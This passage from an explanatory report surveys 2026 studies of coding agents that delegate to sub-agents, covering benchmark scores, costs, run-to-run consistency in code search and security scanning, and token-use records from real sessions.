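| ProgramBench | GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5 | 84.2 | 2.6 times |

The gains of 1.2 to 4.7 points are hard to distinguish from chance. With GPT-5.6 Sol, two runs of the same setup on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average. On 10 of the 30 tasks, sub-agents raised the score in one repetition and lowered it in the other. More than half of the largest gain came from one task, on which the single agent scored 13.0 and the team scored 87.7. Still, all four averages were higher with sub-agents.

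Lyu and colleagues scored the unfinished code every five minutes, so they could also compare the setups at equal cost. In that comparison, the team never led on either benchmark. After $3 of spending on ProgramBench, for example, the single GPT-5.6 Sol agent passed 67.6 percent of the tests, while the team had no working program yet.

Sub-agents did save time on NL2Repo, cutting the average run from 27 minutes to 19. After five minutes, the team had passed 47.2 percent of the tests, compared with 16.9 percent for the single agent. NL2Repo tests each module separately, so a module counts as soon as it is finished. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the team was no faster on ProgramBench, which tests the whole program, and the program can't run until the modules are joined.

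Costs rose even when the sub-agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, whose tokens cost about a twentieth as much as Sol's. The cost per task went from $3.02 to $5.12 on NL2Repo and from $5.69 to $6.08 on ProgramBench. Given Luna's low prices, most of that money probably went on the Sol main agent, which had to brief the sub-agents and combine their code. Scores also fell, to 65.3 on NL2Repo and 74.0 on ProgramBench, both below the single agent's.

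### Asking a single agent to check more

On ProgramBench, sub-agents helped more with hard tasks than with easy ones. To find out why, Lyu and colleagues read 17 single-agent runs on seven hard tasks. Every run had stopped right after a check passed, although many hidden tests still failed. In one run, the agent was rebuilding a database tool and never connected it to a database.

They then added a sentence to the single agent's prompt. It began "Before implementing, probe the reference executable across its whole public interface" and told the agent to record the original program's outputs and check its own program against them. If the team's advantage came from checking more, this probe sentence should give a single agent much of the same benefit. The table shows average scores on 16 hard tasks and how many times per run the agents typically ran the original and new programs on the same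 input.

| Model | Single agent's score | Gain from sub-agents | Gain from the probe sentence | Comparisons: single, sub-agents, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4 | +8.8 | +6.7 | 15, 17, 24 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5 | +6.0 | +0.8 | 7, 26, 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5 | +2.8 | −1.5 | 19, 56, 10 |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, adding the probe sentence to a single agent achieved three quarters of the sub-agents' average gain. It raised the cost by 50 percent, compared with 275 percent for the sub-agent team. On a task called atlas, the single agent passed 47 percent of the tests without the sentence and 75 percent with it, while the team passed 77 percent. Results like this raise the average, though. The median gain was 4.9 points with sub-agents and 1.3 with the sentence, so on a typical hard task the sentence achieved about a quarter of the sub-agents' gain.

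Of the two newer models, GPT-6 Sol made hardly any more comparisons after reading the sentence, and GPT-6.1 Sol made fewer. Lyu and colleagues suggest that GPT-6.1 Sol already checks about as much as it needs to. Working alone, it ran for 67 minutes before stopping, twice as long as GPT-5.6 Sol, and passed 88 percent of the tests on atlas. Sub-agents raised that score by only 2 points. On this account, the gain from sub-agents shrank from 8.8 to 2.8 points because newer single agents no longer stop so early.

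The account fits the GPT-6.1 Sol results well but the rest of the table poorly. GPT-6 Sol worked for less time and made fewer comparisons than GPT-5.6 Sol, yet it gained less from sub-agents. The team's gain was largest with GPT-5.6 Sol, where the team made barely more comparisons than the single agent, and smallest with GPT-6.1 Sol, where it made three times as many. The counts don't show what the agents checked, which may well matter more than how often they checked.

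Whether the gain shrinks depends on the tasks. On the ten hard tasks in the random ProgramBench sample, the median gain grew from 2.0 to 5.6 to 8.4 points over the same three models. Results varied so much between runs that confirming a trend in either direction would take more repetitions.

### Starting again with an empty conversation

Each sub-agent also starts with an empty conversation, unlike a long-running main agent. Lyu and colleagues tested whether this matters by letting single agents work far past the point where they would normally stop. They used three hard ProgramBench tasks: delta, which displays differences between files; lightningcss, which compresses web style sheets; and solar, a compiler for the blockchain language Solidity.

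After 8 to 12 hours, when the scores were rising only slowly, they copied the code and continued in two ways. One agent resumed its old conversation, which Codex compacted whenever it grew too long. The other agent worked on the same code but started with an empty conversation, which was cleared every three hours.

Over the next hour, the fresh sessions made faster progress in all six comparisons (three tasks with each of two models). The resumed session later caught up in every comparison except delta with GPT-6.1 Sol. There, the resumed session spent its first hour on syntax highlighting, the one item still open in its notes, and six hours later it passed the same tests as before. The fresh sessions read the notes and the manual, tried many options and inputs, and gained 10 to 20 tests within half an hour.

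A new main agent with sub-agents, given the same code, improved the score sooner than the fresh single agent did, but it spent more. When it had spent as much as the fresh single agent spent in total, its score was about the same with GPT-5.6 Sol and about 1.5 points lower with GPT-6.1 Sol. If a developer's session has stalled, clearing the conversation is therefore worth trying before adding agents.

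### Modular code and the gaps between modules

In these long runs, delta was the only task on which the team clearly beat a single agent at equal cost with both models. With GPT-5.6 Sol, fresh sessions didn't bring the single agent level with the team, so Lyu and colleagues examined the structure of the code. The single agent had written all 7,728 lines in one file, while the team had written 22 files. Long files and functions are generally harder to change safely, and the single agent kept reworking the same ones.

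The comparison rests on one run per setup, so it is a case study. On lightningcss, the single GPT-5.6 Sol agent also put everything in one file, and it matched the team. The team also had instructions to divide the program into modules and test each one. In a control run on delta, a single agent with those instructions closed at most a quarter of the gap with the team, so something besides the instructions helped the team.

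Dividing the code also caused failures of the kind Yan predicted. On solar with GPT-5.6 Sol, the main agent added code that rejected any string followed by a line break. Every import line in Solidity has one, so programs with imports stopped compiling. The agent then ran 27 checks, all on one-line programs, and did not notice the problem. This and other mistakes by the main agent caused 138 tests that had passed earlier to fail. The team finished 20 points behind the single agent, though most of that gap came from tests the team had never passed.

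An extra run on the programming language Lua fits Yan's argument even more closely. The main agent wrote the core of the interpreter and gave each of the nine standard libraries to a sub-agent. Some libraries needed access to the core's call stack, the record of which functions are currently running. The sub-agents' instructions didn't cover this access, and no agent built it. That omission accounts for 69 of the 76 tests that only the single agent passed.

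Both single agents and teams with sub-agents broke working code, but the teams did so more often and more seriously. Of 30 long runs with sub-agents, 2 ended with a program that wouldn't build, compared with none of the 38 long single-agent runs.

### The same comparison in Claude Code

Lyu and colleagues repeated parts of the study in Claude Code with Opus 5.5, using one run per setup and task. On ten randomly chosen ProgramBench tasks, allowing Opus to delegate raised the average score from 90.7 to 95.5 and made the work 3.1 times as expensive. Nearly all of the improvement came from three hard tasks, where the score rose by 12.6 to 18.6 points. On six of the others, Opus started no more than two sub-agents and scored within 2 points of what it scored when working alone.

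On ten NL2Repo tasks, Opus scored 94.4 alone, 90.5 with Opus sub-agents and 88.0 with sub-agents on the cheaper Haiku 4.5. Almost all of the drop came from one task, on which both sub-agent teams left out helper code that the tests needed. The three averages on the other nine tasks were within 2 points of each other. Sub-agents added at most 40 percent to the cost, much less than in Codex.

Opus also tended to stop early when it worked alone. On atlas, it finished after an hour with a score of 81.7. It reached 91.1 when told to continue for four hours, and 91.5 when given the probe sentence.

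The probe sentence did not always help. In a harness from the Chinese company DeepSeek, it did not raise GPT-5.6 Sol's score on four hard ProgramBench tasks. NL2Repo, like most real projects, has no original program to run, so the researchers instead told the agent to check every example in the specification. The agent's score fell on all four tasks they tried.

Models also differ in whether they use sub-agents. Given the same sentence allowing sub-agents in Claude Code, Grok 4.6 and MiniMax-M3 did not delegate on either of the two hard tasks they attempted.

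### Why other trials had better results

The kind of work delegated explains part of the difference. Delegent's main agent wrote the code itself and delegated mostly searching and testing, whereas the teams in Codex also divided the writing. In Yuan and colleagues' results, existing methods that split whole coding tasks scored below a single agent every time, which fits this pattern. Chase's distinction between reading and writing holds up fairly well, though the study of code questions is the obvious exception.

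Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues compared delegation with an index, while the FastContext experiments compared it with the same main model searching alone. In the FastContext experiments, scores on a benchmark also called SWE-QA stayed level or rose slightly when the main model used an explorer. So a delegated search can be about as accurate as the main agent's own, and a good index may be more accurate than either.

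What the sub-agent reports may also matter. FastContext returns locations that the main agent can check, whereas the delegating agent in the other study received a summary of code it mostly hadn't seen. Nobody has yet compared the two kinds of report within one harness, though the experiment would be cheap and useful.

The cost figures also depend on the baseline. In the Codex study, the baseline was a single agent without sub-agents, and adding them multiplied the cost. Delegent's baseline was a Claude Code setup that could already delegate to the frontier model, so some of its savings may come from removing the kind of overhead that Lyu and colleagues measured.

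Instructions probably account for much of the rest. Codex's main agent was free to delegate any task, and it lost about 2 points on each benchmark with Luna as the sub-agent. Delegent's losses with its smallest model disappeared once it had an instruction on what to delegate. Harness design can also reduce the cost of coordinating agents. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) describes how Cursor had an older and a newer version of its multi-agent system each build the database program SQLite from scratch. The newer version coordinated its agents better and achieved similar quality at a fraction of the cost.

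The effect of task difficulty is harder to explain. Samway and colleagues, who built their own team of agents for ProgramBench, found the largest gains on easy tasks, while Codex's built-in sub-agents helped most on hard ones. Sub-agents can also help a strong model. Opus 5.5 averaged above 90 when working alone, but gained more than 12 points from sub-agents on three tasks it had left unfinished.

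## Repeated runs: how consistent searching and scanning are

Many comparisons in the previous section used one to three runs per task, and two runs of the same setup often gave different scores. More runs would show which setup does better on average. But a developer usually runs a search or security scan only once, so it also matters how much the answer would change on a second run.

### Average success and consistency

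Suppose a steady system always solves the same 60 of 100 tasks, while an erratic system has a 0.6 probability of solving each task on any run. Both average 60 percent. If each task is run three times, the steady system would solve 60 percent of the tasks every time, while the erratic system would be expected to solve 21.6 percent (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) every time.

This is the all-k-succeed measure, usually written pass^k: the chance that k runs of a task all succeed, averaged over tasks. To estimate it, researchers run each task m times and count the successes, c. They then work out what share of all possible groups of k runs contain only successes:

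pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from c. A task solved in 6 of 10 runs adds 20/120, or about 0.17, to the average for k = 3. A related measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. For k = 3 it is 60 percent for the steady system and 93.6 percent for the erratic one, so erratic systems suit people who can check an answer and try again.

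*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested 12 coding setups ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. One setup solved 34.4 percent of tasks on average but only 15.5 percent five times out of five. A stronger one averaged 63.5 percent and solved 49.1 percent five times out of five. If all tasks had been equally hard, the figures for five successes would have been about 0.5 and 10 percent. The agents therefore nearly always solve some tasks, nearly always fail others, and succeed at the rest on some runs but not others. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always choose the most likely next token, did not remove the variation.

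Newer models can have very stable average scores across runs. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a test of web programming, the standard deviation of Claude Fable 5's overall grade was 0.004 across three runs, compared with about 0.025 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. But scores on individual tasks can change even when the average is stable. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) reports that, depending on the setup, 23 to 51 percent of tasks scored zero in one run and above zero in another.

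Low variation can also mean steady failure, as with one agent in *SWE-NFI* (2026) that scored 0.0 in all five runs. The same problem affects the consistency score in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by a Princeton group, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026). The group ran 15 models five times per task and scored each task's consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if half succeed. Consistency was low across all the models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. That consistency is not enough to recommend small models as cheap sub-agents, because a model also scores 1 on a task it always fails. The tasks were also general-assistant and customer-service work, not coding.

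### How delegation could help or hurt

There are good reasons to expect sub-agents to make results more consistent. A sub-agent defined in a file starts with the same instructions every time. Narrow tools give it fewer ways to go wrong, and it starts with an empty conversation, so it isn't affected by whatever happened to build up in a long session. If it has to report a list of files and line numbers, a finding is also less likely to be lost in a summary.

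Sub-agents can make repeated runs less consistent, because each one adds model steps with their own randomness and a hand-off can fail. The main agent writes a new brief each time, so one search for the login code may cover src/lib and the next may not. It may also delegate in one run and do the work itself in another.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) found such mixed behaviour in five file-review tasks, each run 20 times per model. When the agents were free to choose whether to delegate, Sonnet 5 did so in 61 of 100 runs and Fable 5 in 44. Differences between the tasks may explain some of this variation. Opus 5 apparently delegated only on request, and Smyth and colleagues cite a bug report that Claude Code's built-in instructions required this. An update to the harness can therefore change how often a team's agents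 delegate.

In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited delegation. Requiring it increased the share of reviews that opened every file, both for the Claude models as a group and for two of the three GPT models. In the runs where agents could choose whether to delegate, they reported a planted flaw 83 percent of the time if they had read all the relevant lines, and 2 percent if they had not. Reliably opening every file therefore removes one source of variation between runs, but the experiment did not test whether every run found the same flaws.

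### The closest experiment

Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, came closest to testing the effect of a search sub-agent on consistency. They gave three models 65 bug-fixing tasks, ten times each, with six sets of tools. The simplest set was only a Unix shell. Another added narrow tools for searching, viewing and editing files. A third added a sub-agent running on the same model, which took a question in plain language, searched with ordinary shell commands and returned pieces of code.

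Average resolve rates were similar across the tool sets. The table gives pass^9, the chance that nine runs all succeed.

| Model | Shell only | With narrow tools | With search sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Coder-30B | 2.0% | 9.4% | 3.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 26.6% | 28.0% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 28.3% | 29.5% |

The sub-agent made Sonnet more consistent and Kimi less so, but the changes were about three of 65 tasks for Sonnet and about two for Kimi, so chance could explain both. The narrow tools helped all three models, and the gains for Qwen and Kimi persisted when Xu and colleagues ran three times as many attempts. They attribute the improvement mainly to fewer malformed commands and broken edits. This supports giving sub-agents narrow tools, although here the main agent used them.

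With the sub-agent, all three models also chose fewer of the same files across two runs on the same task, probably because their plain-language questions varied more than their shell searches did. The final fixes varied hardly more than before. Reading different files does no harm if it leads to the same fix and tests can confirm that fix. In a search or a security scan, though, the result is the list of places found, so reading different files can change the answer.

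### Scanning the same code twice

Rule-based static analysers, a long-established alternative to language models for security scanning, examine code without running it. A typical rule follows data from where a user can enter it to a dangerous operation, such as a database query, and reports any path that lacks a safety check. A deterministic analyser gives the same output every time it applies the same rules to the same code.

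Semgrep, which sells such an analyser, tested how well two early coding agents could find flaws on their own. In *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025), the agents scanned 11 large Python web applications, and researchers checked all 445 findings by hand. They judged 86 percent of Claude Code's findings and 82 percent of Codex's to be false. Three identical scans of one application for flaws that let a user open other people's records produced 3, 6 and 11 findings. Semgrep suspected that context rot and compaction caused the variation but did not test this.

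Such changes also disrupt the software that tracks flaws. Many systems mark a flaw as fixed when it no longer appears in the latest scan. If a model misses a flaw in one scan and finds it again in the next, these systems open a new ticket even though nobody has changed the code.

Newer models still vary between runs. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) had five configurations of Claude models scan ten small JavaScript projects five times each. The reference list of flaws came from an analyser sold by their employer, Snyk. Of the models' 158 findings that were on the list, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 that were not, 80 appeared only once. Opus 4.6 at medium effort produced five findings outside the list, all of which appeared more than once, while Sonnet 4.6 at medium effort produced 60, of which 37 appeared only once.

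A finding that appears in every run can still be wrong. In one project, all 25 model runs reported that an attacker could insert commands into a database query, but the function only printed the query without running it. In another, all 25 runs reported a flaw of the same type that was probably real and that Snyk's analyser had missed. The analyser would keep missing it until someone changed its rules.

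*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four WordPress plugins, each with one publicly known flaw, and ran each of five prompts three times. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same verdict on the known flaw in all three runs for 95 percent of the combinations of plugin and prompt. The figure was 85 percent for GPT-5.4 in Codex, 75 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 50 percent for two Qwen models. But no model ever found the flaw in one of the plugins, and those repeated misses count as consistent. Without that plugin, the figures fall to 93, 80, 67 and 33 percent. Although Gemini was the most consistent, Claude found the known flaws most often, in 63 percent of runs compared with Gemini's 48 percent.

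Prompts that named the type of flaw generally improved detection, which supports using several narrow scanning sub-agents rather than one with a general brief. Results still vary between runs with more capable models. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* reports run-to-run differences of up to 30 percent in the number of findings and their severity rankings.

### Using an analyser to choose the places

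A team can combine the two methods. A scanning sub-agent runs the analyser, opens each location the analyser flags and sorts the results into real flaws, false alarms and uncertain cases. The main agent receives only the sorted list. If the command and rules stay fixed, only the sorting varies. Saving the analyser's full output to a file lets a reviewer see what the model dismissed.

Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026) describes a commercial system of this kind, in which static analysis lists places to examine and a model judges them one at a time. On Semgrep's own benchmark, the system found 43.5 percent of the known flaws, while the same model, Opus 4.8, found 12.6 percent when given only a carefully written prompt. About 30 percent of the findings from each were false. The 2025 rates were far higher, but those tests used different code and models, so the difference is not evidence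 of a trend. Semgrep lists consistency among its four measures but gives no figure for it.

Wu, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM (2026) did measure the consistency of a similar system in *The History Is the Detector*. They turned past security fixes into 1,033 search rules. Ordinary software uses the rules to list suspicious places in a program and discards the obviously harmless ones. Agents running on a language model judge the rest. The team scanned Pillow, a Python image library, ten times with the small model gpt-5-mini, and the software sent the agents the same 8,115 places every time.

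Each of the ten runs reported between 125 and 147 flaws, but not always in the same places. Together they reported 243 different places, and only 56 of them appeared in every run. A typical run had 134 findings, so fewer than half of its findings were shared by all ten runs. Across all 8,115 places judged, 93 percent got the same verdict every time. The list of findings varied more than the verdicts overall because it was short and contained many of the borderline cases.

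Each agent judged a batch of about six places that shared a rule and a file, and verdicts within a batch tended to change together. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend small batches. This advice applies to sub-agents too, because one unusual line of reasoning can affect everything in a brief.

When a scan checks a fixed list of places, repeating it can make up for the model's unreliable judgment but cannot find flaws outside the list. Developers later disclosed 21 vulnerabilities in that version of Pillow. The rules and filters passed only five of them to the model and left out the other 16. A typical run reported just one of the five, but ten runs together reported four.

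Wu and colleagues also ran larger models once each on the same 8,115 places. A single gpt-5-mini run included 78 percent of the findings from GPT-5.5, about the same as the 79 percent overlap between two gpt-5-mini runs. Each gpt-5-mini run cost about $161, compared with $900 for GPT-5.5. Five runs of the small model therefore cost less than one of the large model, and they would find 86 percent of what the small model reported in ten runs. But models vary in how readily they report a flaw. Sonnet 4.6 reported only 8 findings and Gemini 3.1 Pro 36, and it is unclear how many real flaws they missed and how many false alarms they avoided.

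Pooling the findings from several runs also accumulates false alarms. Suppose each scan has a 0.6 probability of finding a real flaw and a 0.2 probability of raising a particular false alarm, independently of the other scans. In three runs, the real flaw appears at least once 94 percent of the time and the false alarm 49 percent. Keeping only findings that appear at least twice reduces these figures to 65 and 10 percent. Pooling therefore makes sense when a later step can test each finding. Wu and colleagues scanned 14 other projects and investigated 2,125 findings further. They rejected 1,099, or 52 percent, and for 644 they obtained evidence by running the code.

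### One developer's 288 runs

A developer who writes as yunany90 published a test of Claude Code's search sub-agents in November 2026. It is one person's experiment, but a careful one, with the questions, answers and scoring rules registered in advance. Answering the 12 questions meant finding every place in an open-source project that met some condition, such as creating a particular error, and there were 151 places to find in total. Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered each question three times in each of four setups. In one, the prompt contained only the question. In the other three, it also told the model to search with the Explore sub-agent, set to low, medium or high reasoning effort.

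| Condition | Haiku: places found | Haiku: cost per run | Opus: places found | Opus: cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 98% | $0.0056 | 100% | $0.16 |
| Explore, low effort | 97% | $0.0098 | 99% | $0.39 |
| Explore, medium effort | 98% | $0.011 | 99% | $0.51 |
| Explore, high effort | 99% | $0.012 | 100% | $0.48 |

Delegation made no real difference to the share of places found, but it raised the cost by 74 to 221 percent and took two to three times as long. The sub-agents always ran on the same model as the main agent, so there was no saving from using a cheaper one. As yunany90 points out, both models found almost everything without delegating, which left little room for improvement. The test also used only medium-sized projects, one wording and one version of Claude Code. Because of these limits, it provides little evidence of how consistent harder searches would be.

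Claude Code never delegated unless instructed to in the prompt, in 72 runs here and 504 in an earlier test. Its delegation was more predictable than the behaviour of the models in the file-review tasks.

Scripts that start Claude Code can also get unreliable results because Explore runs in the background, and the program may first return a message that the search is still running. In 210 of the test's 216 runs with sub-agents, the first result did not contain the answer. A script that stopped at the first result would have received at most 9 percent of the correct places, even though the search had worked.

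### The missing trial

No study seems to have isolated the effect of sub-agents on how much the findings of a search or scan vary. A suitable trial would keep the model, harness and code the same and compare four conditions:

- The main agent may not delegate.
- It must delegate, using a fixed brief.
- It must delegate, but writes its own brief.
- It decides for itself whether to delegate.

Comparing the two kinds of brief would show how much variation comes from the main agent's wording, and comparing required with optional delegation would show how much comes from its changing decisions about whether to delegate. The agent that isn't allowed to delegate should get the same scanning instructions and narrow tools as the sub-agent. Otherwise, any benefit from the instructions and tools could look like a benefit of the separate conversation.

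The code should contain known flaws and harmless code that resembles them, and the flaws should be hard enough to find that a single agent misses a fair number of them. For each flaw, the researchers would calculate the chance that several runs all find it. They would also record the average detection rate, the false alarms that appear in only one run, and the cost.

Three runs per condition would be too few. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on one machine-learning task. Results typically varied more between runs of the same pairing than between the averages of the six pairings. With three runs of each, the weaker of two pairings came out ahead 28 to 44 percent of the time, and telling agents apart reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs each. A trial that covers many programs needs fewer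 runs of each one. With 40 programs and 20 runs of each per condition, the trial would take 3,200 runs and cost between $500 and $1,600 at the prices yunany90 paid for Opus. Full security scans would cost more.

The trial should also compare the conditions at equal cost. In yunany90's test, one delegated Opus search cost as much as two or three ordinary ones. In the Pillow scans, one run found 55 percent of all the places that ten runs reported, and three pooled runs found 76 percent. A team could therefore spend the money for sub-agents on repeating the search without them.

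## Records of use: where the tokens go and what builders report

In nearly all the trials so far, researchers chose the tasks, and in many the prompt told the agent to delegate. Logs of ordinary work show how often a coding assistant delegates and what share of the tokens its sub-agents use. Few such logs are public because they contain private code, and the most detailed study covers one person.

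### Ten weeks of one engineer's sessions

*Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) examines the records Claude Code kept while one engineer worked with it from June to August 2026. They cover 42 sessions, 752 requests from the engineer and 0.99 billion tokens, across six projects. The researchers chose the project folders afterwards by looking through them, and left out those that seemed to hold fewer than about a million tokens. They could not find two other folders. Larger projects are therefore over-represented, and one engineer's habits may not be typical.

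Cached text that the model reread made up 94.8 percent of the tokens, and the model's output made up 0.4 percent. In sessions of at least 20 turns, the cached text read per turn grew from an average of 70,000 tokens in the first tenth of the session to 372,000 in the last. It grew by a factor of only 1.4 within a single request, so most of the reread text came from earlier requests.

Claude Code used a sub-agent in 44 of the 746 requests it worked on, or 5.9 percent. It delegated most often on review requests, in 8 of 34. Of the 123 sub-agents it started, 17 ran in the background and have no record of token use. The researchers analysed the other 106, all of which finished their work.

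| Sub-agent | Runs | Model requests | Tokens | Median time | File edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 57 | 891 | 37.8 million | 107 seconds | 0 |
| General-purpose | 38 | 260 | 11.1 million | 56 seconds | 41 |
| Plan | 11 | 183 | 10.9 million | 577 seconds | 0 |

About half of Explore's tool calls were file reads, and a fifth were searches. Plan used the most tokens per run, averaging nearly a million, compared with about 660,000 for Explore and 290,000 for the general-purpose sub-agent. These sub-agents rarely edited files, adding 282 lines and removing 202 over ten weeks. Most of their requests ran on Haiku 4.5. Because Explore now uses the main conversation's model by default, the same usage would probably cost more today.

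The records also support the case for giving sub-agents separate conversations. Sub-agent requests averaged about 45,000 tokens, compared with 267,000 in the main conversation. If the main agent had made the sub-agents' 1,334 requests itself, at its average conversation length, it would have processed about 356 million tokens instead of 60 million. The real difference may be smaller, since an agent may delegate early in a session, when the main conversation is still short.

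The main conversation's log leaves out most of the tokens that sub-agents use, because the count returned with each report covers only the sub-agent's last request. In one run, eight requests read 284,186 cached tokens, but the log showed 54,079. Over the 106 runs, the log showed 6.0 million tokens instead of 59.8 million. Counting every request, and including the background sub-agents whose records survive, raises delegated work from 0.6 percent of all tokens to at least 6.4 percent. Other versions of Claude Code may record token use differently.

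### The energy estimates

Vartziotis and colleagues could not measure the electricity that Anthropic's servers used, so they estimated it in two ways. EcoLogits, an existing estimator, bases its calculation on output and ignores the length of the conversation. It gives about 10 kilowatt-hours for the ten weeks. Their own estimator gives about 248 kilowatt-hours, with a range of 105 to 585.

The two estimates differ mainly in how they treat cached text. Caching avoids processing the text again, but the model still reads the stored data each time it generates a token. The energy for these reads grows roughly with the length of the conversation times the length of the output, and makes up about 90 percent of the higher estimate.

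In tests on three open models, the time per output token rose steadily with the length of the conversation. This supports the mechanism, but not the size of the estimate. The estimator extends an earlier model by some of the same researchers, who had checked it on requests with 500 tokens of input and 500 of output, whereas the median request here contained about 153,000 tokens. Vartziotis and colleagues think their figures are towards the high end of what is plausible.

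Counting the sub-agents' full token use raises the total by only about 5 percent, partly because much of their work ran on Haiku. For the same tokens, the estimator assigns Opus about ten times as much energy as Haiku. Small models therefore probably save energy, though they would save less if they needed more attempts.

### Reading the same code twice

Delegation saves less when the main agent repeats a sub-agent's reading, as the earlier worked example showed. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*. They recorded 300 runs of Claude Code on SWE-bench Verified, with Sonnet 4.6 as the main model and Haiku 4.5 for sub-agents, and 900 runs of Mini-SWE-Agent, which has no sub-agents. Each benchmark run covers a single issue, so the runs are weak evidence about long sessions.

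A read counted as a repeat if it returned at least five lines, all of which an earlier read had returned. Claude Code made repeat reads in 64 percent of tasks, and they accounted for 5.0 percent of the cost. In half of these repeats, the main agent reread code that a sub-agent had fetched, about once per task. In one Django task, the main agent reread 20 lines of one file and 85 of another after a sub-agent had covered both. Those reads accounted for 7 percent of the task's cost.

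If these repeats cost as much as the others, rereading after a hand-off accounted for about 2.5 percent of the bill, a modest price for delegation. But the count leaves out reads that only partly overlap, and some of the rereading is useful because an agent needs the exact code before editing it. Hu and colleagues attribute the repeats to sub-agents returning summaries instead of the code.

The researchers tried three remedies on 200 other tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 100 from SWE-bench Pro. One was CodeGraph, a search index of functions, classes and the links between them. The other two were sets of rules added to the agent's instructions, one written by a model that had studied earlier runs and one by the researchers. The table shows the changes for Claude Code.

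| Remedy | Repeated reads, Verified | Cost, Verified | Repeated reads, Pro | Cost, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGraph | −84% | +8% | −76% | +12% |
| Rules written by a model | −45% | −1% | −34% | −9% |
| Rules written by the researchers | −65% | −14% | −60% | −2% |

Only three of the cost changes, the 12 percent rise and the falls of 9 and 14 percent, exceed the normal variation between runs. CodeGraph nearly eliminated the repeats but didn't save money. With it, the main agent stopped using sub-agents, which had made 4.8 requests per task on Verified and 11.0 on Pro. About the same number of tokens then went through Sonnet, at three times Haiku's price. This is indirect evidence that the Haiku sub-agents had been saving money.

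Under the researchers' rules, the agent must state what it expects to find before it searches, reuse what it already has and justify any rereading. The rules also cover repeated tests and near-duplicate scripts, so the 14 percent saving doesn't come only from less reading. The share of Verified tasks solved fell by 1.5 percentage points. Producing the model's rules for Claude Code cost $22.76, more than twice what they saved over the 300 tasks.

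### How much of the work is reading

The share of work that is reading limits how much a search sub-agent can take over, and estimates of that share vary widely. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Pruner*, found that when Mini-SWE-Agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, reading took 76.1 percent of the tokens, running programs 12.1 percent and editing 11.8 percent. In the FastContext team's 300 runs, reading and searching took 46.5 percent of tokens. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, found that exploration took up 30 percent of Sonnet 4.5's turns in the OpenHands harness.

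These figures measure different things. Wang and colleagues counted every command that displays a file, including the last look at a file before editing it, which the main agent would normally have to do itself. Bai and colleagues divided each run into stages and counted turns, so their figure leaves out reading done while fixing or testing. The 60 percent in the worked example falls between the highest and lowest of these figures.

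Wang and colleagues used their figure to argue for their own tool, which reduces the cost of reading and doesn't need a sub-agent. The main agent attaches a question to each read, and a model with 0.6 billion parameters removes the lines that aren't relevant to the question. With Sonnet 4.5, the tool cut the cost per task by 27 percent, and the agent solved 360 of 500 tasks instead of 353.

Bai and colleagues have the largest set of runs, in which eight models each attempted all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified four times. One of the researchers works for All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands. On average, the most expensive of a model's four runs on a task cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the models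 viewed and edited the same files more often.

Models also differ in how many tokens they need. Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2 each used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5, and the models' ranking by token use stayed much the same on the 230 tasks that all eight solved. A sub-agent with a low price per token can therefore still be expensive to run. The models' advance estimates of their own token use were usually too low and correlated only weakly or moderately with the actual figures (0.39 at best), so teams can't rely on them for budgeting.

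### What builders report

Companies that build agents see many more deployments than researchers do, but they choose which ones to describe. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) reports that several large customers did better after moving the work of routers, planners and specialist sub-agents into one main loop. The single agent used skills, which are sets of instructions that it loads only when needed. It often produced better results than the version with sub-agents, cost less and responded faster. One company had about a dozen specialists behind a single customer-facing agent, which made the agent slow and its tone hard to keep consistent. Anthropic thinks many companies give each team its own sub-agent, so the system resembles the organisation chart.

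The article recommends keeping sub-agents in three situations:

- A single agent's performance measurably declines as its context fills up.
- Several tasks can run in parallel, each with a fresh context that the system can discard afterwards.
- A single agent has trouble choosing among its tools, or its instructions conflict.

A sub-agent that searches code and then closes fits the second description well, so the advice doesn't contradict the favourable results for explorers. It is also unclear how far lessons from customer-facing agents apply to coding. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the advice, because it sells the models and the platform and offers a kit for making the change. Advice that lowers customers' bills costs it some revenue, but a single loop also keeps more of the work on a strong model instead of a cheap one.

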